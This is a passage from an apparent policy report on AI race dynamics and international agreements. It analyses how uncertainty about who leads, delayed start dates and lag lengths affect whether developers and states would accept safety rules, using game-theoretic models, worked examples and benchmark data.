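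Earlier results were less favourable to learning. Finus and Pintassilgo report that Kolstad (2007) and Kolstad and Ulph (2008, 2009) supported Na and Shin's conclusion with slightly different models. Kolstad studied uncertainty that all countries share, as in the last example, but assumed that costs rise in a straight line, which pushes countries towards extreme choices. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. Dellink and Finus's *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (2012) used a more detailed climate model with varied regions and side payments, and reached much more positive conclusions about learning.

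In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (2009), the working paper behind their 2013 article of the same name, Finus and Pintassilgo say that learning does harm only in exceptional conditions. Their analysis suggests that a veil of uncertainty is most useful when countries are less sure how the gains will be divided than how large they will be, and cannot pay each other afterwards.

AI treaties involve both kinds of uncertainty, but the analogy with pollution treaties has a serious weakness. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty enjoys cleaner air without helping to cut pollution, whereas staying out of an AI pause might let it overtake everyone who signed.

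### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, introduced an influential model of an AI race with no treaty. As Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it, each team decides how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, however small its margin. The less the winner gave up for safety, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. When the teams are hostile enough to each other, the danger rises as they learn more about their own and their rivals' capability.

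If Aster learns that Boreal is only slightly ahead in the race, it can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a small cut in safety spending. Boreal knows this and cuts its own spending, which gives Aster a reason to cut further. If neither knew how close the race was, both would be less sure that cutting safety spending was worthwhile.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and performance but make winning depend partly on luck. They vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. They also compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owners, or public.

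Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects in their model. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to catch up. Rivals who discover that they are close cut more corners. In a highly decisive race the second effect is stronger, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found. In a moderately decisive race, public information is often safer than private information. Cutting corners then gives a rival less of an advantage, and a rival that knows its position can see this, while one that has to guess may take the risk anyway.

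The result also depends on who can cause a disaster. In the 2016 model, only the winner can. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more it does. Losers tend to be the teams that started behind and took the fewest precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

Information that makes a race more dangerous can make an agreement more valuable, because it lowers what both sides expect to get without one. But they may still fail to reach one, because rivals who have just learned that the race is close also have the most to gain from cheating.

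### Why might a confident leader still join?

A shared danger can give even a likely winner a reason to stop. In *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014) study pollution treaties when damage could jump suddenly, with a probability that depends on how countries behave. They find that full cooperation is possible only when countries face this kind of risk.

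*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. W is the winner's advantage over the loser and ranges from 0 to 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused, so "pause" here means a halt that makes later development safe rather than a permanent ban.

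A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chance of winning, but it also creates the danger. It prefers to join the pause when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1

The symbol σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which Roussel and colleagues also use, the formula gives these results (own calculation).

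| State's chance of winning if both pause | Its chance if it alone races | Cost of catastrophe at which it prefers to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.59 |
| 20% | 53% | 3.14 |

The leading state needs little persuading to pause. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 80 to 95 percent, but would also add a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to a victory it would probably have had anyway. The trailing state more than doubles its chance of winning by racing, so it pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as winning would be good.

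The leader has reason to hold out in Forethought's model but is the first to agree in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the two assume different deals. In Forethought's model, countries divide resources, so the leader gives up part of what it expects to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause removes the danger and leaves the lead intact. A leader should therefore find it much easier to accept a pause that preserves its advantage than a treaty that shares it, while the state behind should find the treaty easier to accept.

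Even when both states prefer a joint pause, they may fail to reach it. If their chances are equal, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe costs at least 1.59, but a race is also stable until the cost reaches about 8.9, because neither state wants to pause alone (own calculation). In that range they need to trust each other. This problem disappears when the leader has an 80 percent chance. Both states then pause above a cost of 3.14 and race below about 2.9. In the narrow range between, the leader pauses while its rival keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

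More uncertainty (a higher σ) makes a pause easier. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for evenly matched states from 1.59 to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formula always produces a winner. In practice, a higher σ makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead, much like a less decisive race in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

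The model does not cover uncertainty about the size of the lead. Roussel and colleagues guess that such uncertainty would also favour a pause, citing a 2016 result by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. That guess is shaky because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the result holds only in highly decisive races.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its conclusions depend on the assumptions that two states choose once, agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and believe that pausing removes all risk. If pausing only reduced the risk from 15 percent to 10 percent, both states would have less reason to join.

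Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when a leader would enter a treaty that gives both sides equal terms. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how someone has used the chip, or block forbidden uses. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side in their model, winning a race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and a state would otherwise win with probability q, it joins when

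U × (1 − d) × q < 1

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning (U) at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe (d) at 10 percent. A state then joins only if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. They write that even a leader with an 80 percent chance might join given plausible values, but with these values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08, or 0.08 more than joining. It would join only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17 percent or the value of winning fell below about 1.39. The state that is behind could also offer better terms. Racing is worth only 0.27 to that state, so it could give the leader the extra 0.08 and still be much better off than in a race.

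At a high enough risk, a state joins even if it is certain to survive as the winner whenever catastrophe is avoided. The inequality puts that point at d = 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print the condition as 1/U, which would be two thirds, but this does not follow from their own formula.)

The shared danger can also let states agree despite some mutual optimism. Two evenly matched states could each believe they had a 70 percent chance of winning and still sign, but neither would sign if each believed its chance was 75 percent.

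Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is better than catastrophe, racing looks more attractive, particularly to a state that expects to lose. They also point out that a state with a huge lead could use part of it to improve safety, which would lower d and make racing attractive again. In both models, therefore, a leader has a reason to join an agreement only while it believes it cannot make the race safe by itself.

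### Conditions that decide the effect

Uncertainty about who will be ahead tends to help when:

- it affects all parties about equally, and the rule creates value or the parties dislike risk;
- the parties would find it hard to compensate each other once they knew their positions;
- a small lead would decide the race, and the rivals would discover that they are close;
- all sides fear a catastrophe, and none is nearly sure of winning.

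Uncertainty tends to hurt when:

- a majority decides, and most voters expect to lose on average because the sure winners are already known;
- each side overrates its own chances and has no reliable way to check them;
- the parties don't know how large the shared danger is, and so cannot tell how strict a rule should be;
- luck plays a large part in the race, and rivals cut corners because they cannot see how far apart they are.

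## How does delaying a rule's start change who supports it?

Brennan and Buchanan expected people to choose fairer rules if the rules would last a long time, since nobody can foresee whom a rule will favour in twenty years. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule doubts that durability is enough. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), he calls a rule a "veil rule" if it curbs self-interest by making deciders unsure who will benefit from their decision. He compares several ways to create that uncertainty, including making decisions durable and delaying when they take effect.

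Making a rule durable may not stop deciders from favoring their own interests, because a rule that lasts twenty years also applies next year. Deciders often have a good idea of how it will affect them then, and if they care much more about the near future than the distant one, they will choose based on those early effects. They may even ignore the later years because they cannot predict them. Vermeule finds this pattern at the convention that drafted the United States Constitution. Delegates reminded each other that they could not know which state their children would live in or how rich their descendants would be, but in many cases they still bargained for what suited their own states at the time.

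When a rule's start is delayed, deciders can't use it to serve their short-term interests, even though they still know what those interests are. Vermeule calls this effect indirect because a delay relies on the uncertainty that already surrounds the long term, rather than hiding information or adding new uncertainty. A delay therefore cannot help if deciders can also predict their long-term position.

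### A pay rise for the next Congress

Vermeule's main example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution, which James Madison introduced in the First Congress and the states finished ratifying only in 1992. Under the amendment, a law changing the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election.

Voters can punish greedy politicians without the amendment, because Congress has to publish its laws and spending. Vermeule argues that the delay matters because it changes who gains from a pay rise. A member who votes for one cannot collect it before the election and may then lose the seat, in which case the money goes to a successor who could be a political rival. Members who expect to lose, who would otherwise be especially keen to take the money while they could, therefore have the least to gain.

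The amendment does much less to restrain a member with a safe seat, who can expect to collect the higher salary anyway. It also does little to restrain senators in the middle of their six-year terms. Covering the whole Senate would mean waiting for three elections, and Vermeule thinks this would delay necessary pay changes for little gain in impartiality.

The Constitution's Emoluments Clause uses a similar delay. Members of Congress who create a government post, or raise its salary, cannot be appointed to it until their current term ends. A president could promise a member the post in return for a vote, but by the end of the term the president may have left office or no longer need the member. The delay makes the promise less believable. Aster and Boreal could face the same problem if one offered to pay years later for the other's signature.

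A fixed start date creates uncertainty about who will gain or lose only for legislators who decide well before it. The Constitution protected slave imports until 1808, and Congress passed its ban in 1807, when Vermeule says it had no such uncertainty. By contrast, the Twenty-Seventh Amendment's waiting period begins again with every new pay law. If an AI rule has a fixed application date, legislators who amend it a month before that date can see whom it is about to constrain.

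### What a delay costs

During the delay, the parties find out who is ahead, and those who expect to lose can try to repeal or postpone the rule before it takes effect, as legislators have already done with some AI duties. Vermeule raises this problem as an objection to durable rules, but it also applies to delayed ones. Decision-makers who expect their successors to overturn an inconvenient rule have little reason to compromise now, and may regard doing so as "unilateral disarmament".

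He also raises discounting as a problem for durability. Deciders care most about the near term, and a delay means the rule doesn't apply then. An impatient government might therefore stop objecting to a rule that starts in three years, but not care enough to help negotiate it.

Delay also means that lawmakers know less about the conditions in which a rule will apply. Vermeule imagines a constitution that delays all legislation by ten years. The delay could greatly weaken self-interest, but the country would live under laws written by people who knew nothing of the previous decade. For AI, even a two-year delay might leave rules similarly out of date.

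Vermeule's most original objection is that people put effort into making rules partly because they hope to gain from them, so a veil that removes the hope of private gain may also remove the effort. He uses this to explain why the Constitution places many veil rules on Congress and very few on the president. The framers feared an overactive legislature and wanted an energetic executive. Someone has to draft an AI treaty, chair the talks and win over reluctant governments, and a veil thick enough to make everyone impartial could leave nobody motivated to do that work.

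### How long would a leader have to wait?

A small model shows both the benefit and the loss of motivation (own illustration). Suppose a rule costs whichever developer is ahead on the application date 10, and gives the one that is behind 14. If Aster has a chance p of being ahead on that date, the rule is worth this much to it:

−10p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 24p

Aster accepts if this is at least zero, which requires p to be at most 14/24, or 0.583.

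Suppose Aster would have a 90 percent chance of being ahead if the rule started today. (It can't be certain, because it has not seen Boreal's unreleased models.) The rule is then worth −7.6 to Aster, which refuses it. But its advantage over even odds, currently 0.4, shrinks as the start moves further away. If it shrinks at a rate of κ per month, Aster's chance of being ahead after a lag of L months is

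p(L) = 0.5 + 0.4 × e^(−κL)

For p(L) to fall to 0.583, e^(−κL) must fall to 0.083/0.4, or 0.208. This happens when κL reaches 1.57. With κ at 0.05, the required lag is 1.57/0.05, or about 31 months.

| Lag in months | Aster's chance of being ahead | Value to Aster | Value to Boreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −7.6 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 72% | −3.3 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 62% | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| 31.4 | 58% | 0.0 | 4.0 |
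| 60 | 52% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Delaying the rule wins Aster's consent but weakens Boreal's support. The rule is worth 11.6 to Boreal if it starts at once and only 4.0 if it starts when Aster is just willing to sign. A longer delay would not give either company a strong reason to campaign for the rule, because its value to each approaches 2 as the delay grows. If Boreal could safely pay Aster between 7.6 and 11.6, the rule could start immediately.

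The size of Aster's lead matters surprisingly little, and far less than how long the lead lasts. Even if Aster were certain to be ahead today, it would accept a start about 36 months away, less than five months later than before.

| κ per month | Time for half the advantage to disappear | Lag Aster needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 31 months |
| 0.01 | 5.8 years | 13 years |
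| 0.001 | 58 years | 131 years |
| 0 | never | no lag is long enough |

When κ is zero, Aster still has a 90 percent chance of being ahead on any date the negotiators choose, so a delay only postpones its expected loss.

The model can also reproduce Vermeule's complaint about durability. Suppose the rule imposes its cost of 10 and gives its benefit of 14 every month, for ever, and Aster discounts the future at a rate of r per month. Aster then accepts when

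e^(−κL) × r/(r + κ) ≤ 0.208

With κ at 0.05 and a discount rate below about 1.3 percent a month, durability is enough to get Aster to sign even if the rule starts at once, because the months in which it expects to lead matter little compared with all the later ones. If it discounts at 5 percent a month, it insists on a lag of about 17 or 18 months. A delay is therefore most useful for winning over an impatient leader, such as a company that must raise money this year or a government close to an election.

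### How quickly do positions change in AI?

The formula for p(L) describes a contest in which two rivals swap places at random, on average κ/2 times a month. If κ is 0.05, the leader changes once every 40 months on average. The lead among individual models has changed far more often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single capabilities index. GPT-4, a model from the American developer OpenAI, held first place for 352 days from March 2023. The top model then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

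The leading model changed 17 times in 28 months, but the leading developer changed less often. Taken at face value, the 17 changes would put κ at about 1.2, and Aster would need a delay of less than six weeks. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, and the two together led for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when it is too small to be statistically meaningful. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, each with a margin of uncertainty more than ten points wide. A company's lead over its competitors therefore lasts longer than the average of about seven weeks between changes, though the contest still looks open. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's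 GPT-6.2 Astra.

The ranking of countries has been much more stable. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Its scores for 2026 fit this pattern. Qwen3.7-Max, which China's Alibaba released in May, did about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

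The chance of seeing no change of leader in the 39 months from GPT-4's release to June 2026 would be 38 percent if κ were 0.05, but only 2 percent if κ were 0.2 (own calculation). So quick reversals between the two countries look unlikely, but this record doesn't show whether a lead would fade within a few years or last for decades.

Other measures suggest that China has nearly caught up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. According to the report, as quoted in Business Today (2026), the two countries "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (Business Times, 2026) reports a similar estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap on the LiveBench tests at 3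 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. A gap of 3 percent in test scores may take a few weeks or most of a year to close, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. On LiveBench, the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Epoch's index is a better guide to persistence because it draws on more tests and measures how long one country takes to match the other. Even so, the contradiction over whether China has ever led is a reason to treat any estimate of κ with caution.

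Forecasts also conflict. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that China's lag could grow to nine months because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Seven weeks earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about China's prospects.

### Holding first place and holding the advantage

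A developer can lose first place on an index without losing much else, because its strategic position also depends on its chips, money and customers, which change more slowly than test rankings. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power available for AI as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest data centre, in Tennessee.

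The kind of position that determines who bears the burden depends on the rule. A duty to test the strongest model before release falls on whichever company ranks first that month, so the companies near the top could be unsure whom it will burden. A limit on total computing power constrains whoever has the most chips, and the United States could predict with some confidence that in two years it would bear more of that burden than China. The two governments could therefore be unsure whom a testing rule would burden when they negotiate it, but fairly sure whom a computing limit would burden.

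AI could also make leads more persistent. If the best system speeds up research on its successor, its developer may pull further ahead of its rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, lists this process, called recursive self-improvement, among the ways the United States could widen its lead over China.

Such a change could make a delayed start useless for winning Aster's support. Suppose κ is 0.05 today but halves every year as AI takes over more research (own illustration). Aster accepts the rule only if the total erosion of its advantage, which was κL in the simple model, reaches 1.57. Here the total never exceeds 0.87, and Aster's chance of being ahead levels off at about 67 percent, so no delay persuades it. The same is true if κ halves in less than about 22 months.

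A runaway lead is less likely the more easily others can copy the leader's discoveries. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That is evidence against a runaway lead so far, but weaker evidence about a future in which research speed depends on how many AI systems a company can run as researchers, because a rival with a copy of the model would still need the chips to run it.

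Qian quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to keep their lead over China as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Policies that protect a country's lead may well make it easier for that country to slow down by itself, but they also lower κ, which makes it less willing to accept a delayed rule that would burden whoever is ahead.

The leader's belief about κ matters more than its true value. In the model, Americans who expect China to catch up should find a delayed rule more acceptable. Qian instead describes people whose fear of losing makes them demand that their country get further ahead first, and nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. The model misses this reaction because it treats the odds as outside the parties' control, whereas real governments can use the lag to improve their odds.

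### Agreeing now to do the right thing later

A delay can also raise support among people who know exactly how a rule will affect them. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, study choices that people think they should make but don't want to, such as using less petrol or saving more. In four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement, people were more likely to make such a choice when it would take effect in the distant future.

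The blog post *Beware Commitment* quotes the design of the policy experiment. Participants first rated how much they thought they should support a programme and how much they wanted to, then stated how strongly they supported or opposed it. Half had been told that it would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and half that it would start as soon as possible. Support was higher among those told it would start in the distant future.

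Just drawing attention to the future can have a similar effect. The University of Notre Dame describes a comparison in which people read about a policy that would help the environment but cost consumers money. Those whose description emphasized the future were more willing to accept the costs than those whose description emphasized the present.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Conner reports that the economist Anna Breman found that regular donors to a nonprofit increased their gifts by more when asked to give more in the future than when asked to give more immediately. This is related evidence, not a replication, because it concerns charitable giving rather than support for public policies.

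Future lock-in can increase support for a delayed rule even when people know how the rule will affect them. Someone who drives to work knows that a higher petrol price will cost him money whether it starts today or in two years. He may still accept the later increase because the sacrifice feels less immediate and his sense of what is right has more influence. Future lock-in could therefore work on a party whose lead is permanent, but only if the people in charge already believe that they should accept the rule. The veil effect doesn't depend on that belief and works even on a purely selfish party, but only when the party's position could change.

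The two effects may also fade for different reasons. The veil effect fades when parties learn who is ahead, which could happen well before the application date. Future lock-in might weaken just because the date is closer, even if everyone's position stays the same. Either change would give a party a reason to ask for a postponement. However, the experiments are a weak guide to how governments or boards would behave, because participants only stated their support and did not bargain with a rival.

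An experiment could separate the effects by giving volunteers real money, making each one a leader or a follower, and asking them to vote on a rule that costs leaders money. Some would know that they would keep their roles until the rule started, while others would know that the organizers might reassign them during the delay. If a longer delay increased support among leaders who were certain to remain leaders, uncertainty about position could not be the reason.

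## How long should the lag be?

In the earlier example, Aster would accept a rule that burdens whoever is ahead only if the rule started about 31 months later. By then the rule might no longer be worth having. Negotiators therefore have to weigh how much each extra month improves the chance of agreement against how much it reduces the rule's usefulness.

A longer lag can win over parties that would refuse an immediate start. It also gives everyone time to prepare. For example, a law that requires outside audits of every large model depends on trained auditors and agreed tests. If the law applies before these exist, developers will either break it or buy worthless audits. A longer lag also gives lawmakers more time to find mistakes in the rule before it binds anyone.

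The most obvious drawback of a long lag is the harm that the rule would have prevented in the meantime. The rule may also be out of date by the time it takes effect, and its opponents have longer to get it repealed.

Lawmakers may weigh these drawbacks badly if somebody else will bear them. A legislator who retires next year might favour a three-year lag because his successor will face the complaints. Posner and Gersen argue that legislatures should use rules about timing to limit such conflicts of interest, both among legislators and between legislators and the public.

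### When is it worth waiting to learn more?

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* takes an idea that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used to study how firms invest and applies it to regulation. A firm may do better to wait before deciding on an investment if it could not recover the cost and does not know what it would earn. Economists call the chance to decide later a real option, and this option has value of its own.

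Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that complying with a safety rule costs developers 60, which they can never recover. The rule is equally likely to prevent harm worth 120 or 20. If lawmakers impose it now, the expected gain is 70 − 60, or 10. If they first find out how large the harm is, they impose the rule only when the harm is worth 120, and the expected gain is 0.5 × (120 − 60), or 30. They should therefore wait if the harm done in the meantime is worth less than 20.

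*Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, an unfinished working paper by Fagan and Khan, summarises a 2004 model by Parisi, Fon and Ghei. In that model, lawmakers wait longer when they cannot recover the cost of making a law, when the conditions the law will face are becoming clearer, when its value is growing and when its early benefits are small. It is doubtful that conditions are becoming clearer for AI, since each new AI system may raise as many questions as experience with the last one settled.

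The argument supports waiting to adopt a rule more strongly than it supports a lag after adoption, because by the time the parties sign, they have already paid for the negotiations. A lag can still save the 60 in the example, but only if lawmakers can cancel the rule before developers spend the money. Lawmakers benefit from what they learn during the lag only if the rule can still be changed, but if it is easy to change, companies that expect to lose from it can press for changes too. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on what evidence would justify a revision.

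The precision of a rule also affects how long lawmakers should wait. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats vagueness as a form of flexibility and concludes that a less precise law needs a shorter delay before enactment. A duty to take reasonable care with dangerous models could start early, because courts can adapt its meaning as the technology changes. A specific limit on computing power is easier to check, but more likely to be wrong if lawmakers choose it too soon.

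Waiting can also remove options. Once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, lawmakers cannot recall the copies by passing a law later. So although the unrecoverable cost of a rule is a reason to act late, the possibility of permanent harm is a reason to act early.

### What if the danger is growing?

Fagan and Khan's own model concerns a crisis that could arrive at any time. A preventive rule makes the crisis less likely and less severe, but costs K to put into effect. If r is the monthly discount rate, the best time to start is when the monthly chance of a crisis, h, reaches

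h = rK / (V − K)

V is the value the rule is expected to save if a crisis would otherwise strike, and K is the cost of implementing the rule. Waiting another month saves rK, where r is the monthly discount rate, because lawmakers bear the cost later. But with probability h the crisis comes during that month, and they lose V, though they also avoid K. So waiting is worthwhile as long as rK exceeds h × (V − K).

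Suppose (own illustration) that a rule costs 10, protects value worth 110, and lawmakers discount at 1 percent a month. They should start the rule when the monthly chance of a crisis reaches 0.1 percent. If that chance is 0.01 percent today and doubles every four months, they should wait about 13 months. If the rule cost 50 instead, they should wait about 25 months, which is only about a year longer because the chance of a crisis grows exponentially.

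The right lag depends heavily on how dangerous AI already is. If the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe today were 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the cheaper rule should start immediately. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, so lawmakers cannot use the formula to pick a date. But it does show that they should start a cheap rule that protects a lot before a crisis becomes likely.

Fagan and Khan then consider people who can take precautions that make the rule work better. A homeowner may stay and repair his house if he expects the government to build a sea wall soon, but he will leave if he expects the flood to come first. People take fewer precautions the later the rule starts, so lawmakers should start it earlier than they would if precautions didn't depend on the date. If they delay, they have to promise stronger protection to keep people preparing.

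*Tomorrow's Climate Law, Today* is more optimistic about long delays. It argues that firms would begin preparing for a future climate duty well before it applied. That seems plausible if firms believe the date will hold. A developer that expects a postponement could save money by not preparing, or spend that money lobbying for the postponement. Fagan and Khan avoid this problem by assuming that citizens and lawmakers want the same outcome.

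### Calculating the best lag

A simple model combines the gain in consent with the loss from waiting (own illustration). Let a be the chance that the parties reject a rule that starts at once. As before, κ is the monthly rate at which today's ranking stops predicting the future one. If the rule starts after L months, the chance that the parties adopt it is

1 − a × e^(−κL)

Suppose also that the rule loses value at a rate of δ a month before it applies, through harm in the meantime, ageing and the risk of repeal. Its expected value, as a share of its full value, is then

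E(L) = (1 − a × e^(−κL)) × e^(−δL)

An extra month raises the chance of adoption but lowers what the rule is worth if adopted. The two effects balance when

a × κ × e^(−κL) = δ × (1 − a × e^(−κL))

Solving for L gives the best lag:

L* = (1/κ) × ln[a(κ + δ)/δ]

If a rule has only a 10 percent chance of adoption when it starts at once, a is 0.9. With κ at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, the best lag is 10 × ln(2.7), or about 9.9 months. The chance of adoption rises to 67 percent, the rule keeps 61 percent of its value, and its expected value rises from 10 to 41 percent. If δ is 0.10, the best lag falls to 5.9 months and the expected value reaches only 28 percent.

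| Lag in months | Chance of adoption | Expected value if δ = 0.05 | Expected value if δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| 6 | 51% | 37% | 28% |
| 10 | 67% | 41% | 25% |
| 15 | 80% | 38% | 18% |
| 24 | 92% | 28% | 8% |

Negotiators only need to get close to the optimum. With δ at 0.05, any lag between 6 and 15 months gives at least nine tenths of the best result. A large mistake is more serious. With δ at 0.10, a 24-month lag is worse than no lag, even though the parties are almost certain to sign.

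The best lag is zero when δ is at least aκ/(1 − a). For the unpopular rule in the example, δ would have to be at least 0.9, so the rule would lose more than half its value every month. For a rule with a 70 percent chance of adoption without delay, δ would only have to be at least about 0.043. The best lag is also zero when κ is zero, because delay then wins no extra support. Lawmakers should therefore not delay a rule that is likely to pass anyway, or one whose opponents know they will stay ahead.

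The formula also limits the best lag to at most 1/δ months, whatever the values of a and κ. That limit is 20 months if δ is 0.05 and 10 months if δ is 0.10. Aster wanted 31 months, which exceeds both. If δ is 0.05, a rule that started after 31 months would keep only 21 percent of its value.

These results depend on invented numbers, and the model leaves out the time needed to comply. If training enough auditors takes at least a year, an audit rule needs a lag of about a year even if the formula gives six months. Provisions that need no auditors could still take effect sooner.

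### How much could AI change during the lag?

One way to measure AI progress is by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. Researchers call this the time horizon. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

If time horizons double every four months, a 24-month lag spans six doublings, a 64-fold increase. A rule signed when AI could do an hour's work would take effect when AI could do 64 hours' work, or about eight working days. Over a lag of 9.9 months, time horizons would grow between five and six times. Over the forty months between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of one group of its duties, they would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold.

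Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over such periods. METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, reported in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every seven months when measured from 2019. Over 24 months, they would grow about 300-fold at the first rate and about 11-fold at the second. METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody could use them to confirm most of the increase in these examples.

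A longer time horizon doesn't by itself make a rule obsolete. A duty to report serious accidents may be just as useful after six doublings, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities that developers must test for could be badly out of date. Negotiators could therefore keep the lag for the testing list short and accept a longer one for the reporting duty if they needed it to win support.

### Rushing to beat the deadline

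Companies may also use the lag to do more of what the rule will restrict. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that American sales of new heavy trucks rose in the months before pollution standards took effect in 2007, then slumped, because some buyers had purchased trucks early to avoid the new engines. Those trucks stayed on the road, so some of the pollution that the standards targeted continued for years.

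Landowners have done the same when a rule would take effect after an event rather than on a set date. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Lueck and Michael examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. If an endangered woodpecker settled on a plot, the law could prevent the owner from cutting the trees. Owners of plots closer to existing woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and did so when the trees were younger. The prospect of restrictions thus led some landowners to destroy habitat that the law was meant to protect.

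An AI developer could finish a training run before a cap applies, as Boreal could in the original example. It could also publish a model that it would later have to keep private, buy chips before a limit on purchases takes effect, or sign long contracts with customers and then argue that the rule would force it to break those contracts. A new model could be more harmful than an old truck, because its developer can run many copies of it and use it to build the next one.

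The length of the lag determines whether a developer can complete a new training run before the rules take effect. If a run takes eight months, a developer can start and finish one during a 12-month lag, but during a five-month lag it can only finish a run it has already begun.

Investments made during the lag can also make the rule harder to enforce. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, discuss US property owners who seek compensation when a new law harms their interests. Claims that fail in court, or that owners only threaten to bring, can still put strong political pressure on a government. A company that spent billions on a data centre during the lag could make a similar complaint, even though it knew about the rule when it started building.

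The parties can prevent much of the rush by covering models that developers begin training after adoption, even if the duties apply later. They could also ban the use of any model above the cap from the application date, no matter when its developer trained it. But these measures bring part of the burden forward. If Aster agreed only because the burden was far away, it may refuse a rule that keeps it from using the time before then.

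### Slowing AI while people learn about its harms

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but carries a risk of misuse that people learn about over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually, slowly at first and then faster.

The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that if the damage from a technology is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, faster improvement is a reason to take the technology up more slowly. Firms that do not bear all the damage will not choose the best pace by themselves. Applying the same restrictions to every sector helps, but usually isn't enough to correct their pace.

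Acemoglu and Lensman's result favours restrictions that start early and loosen as evidence of safety arrives. A long lag before a strict AI rule does almost the opposite, because it lets developers expand freely while people know least about the dangers and restricts them only after people know more. But early restrictions of this kind are the ones a current leader is least likely to accept, so negotiators may have to choose between the best pace and one that everyone will agree to.

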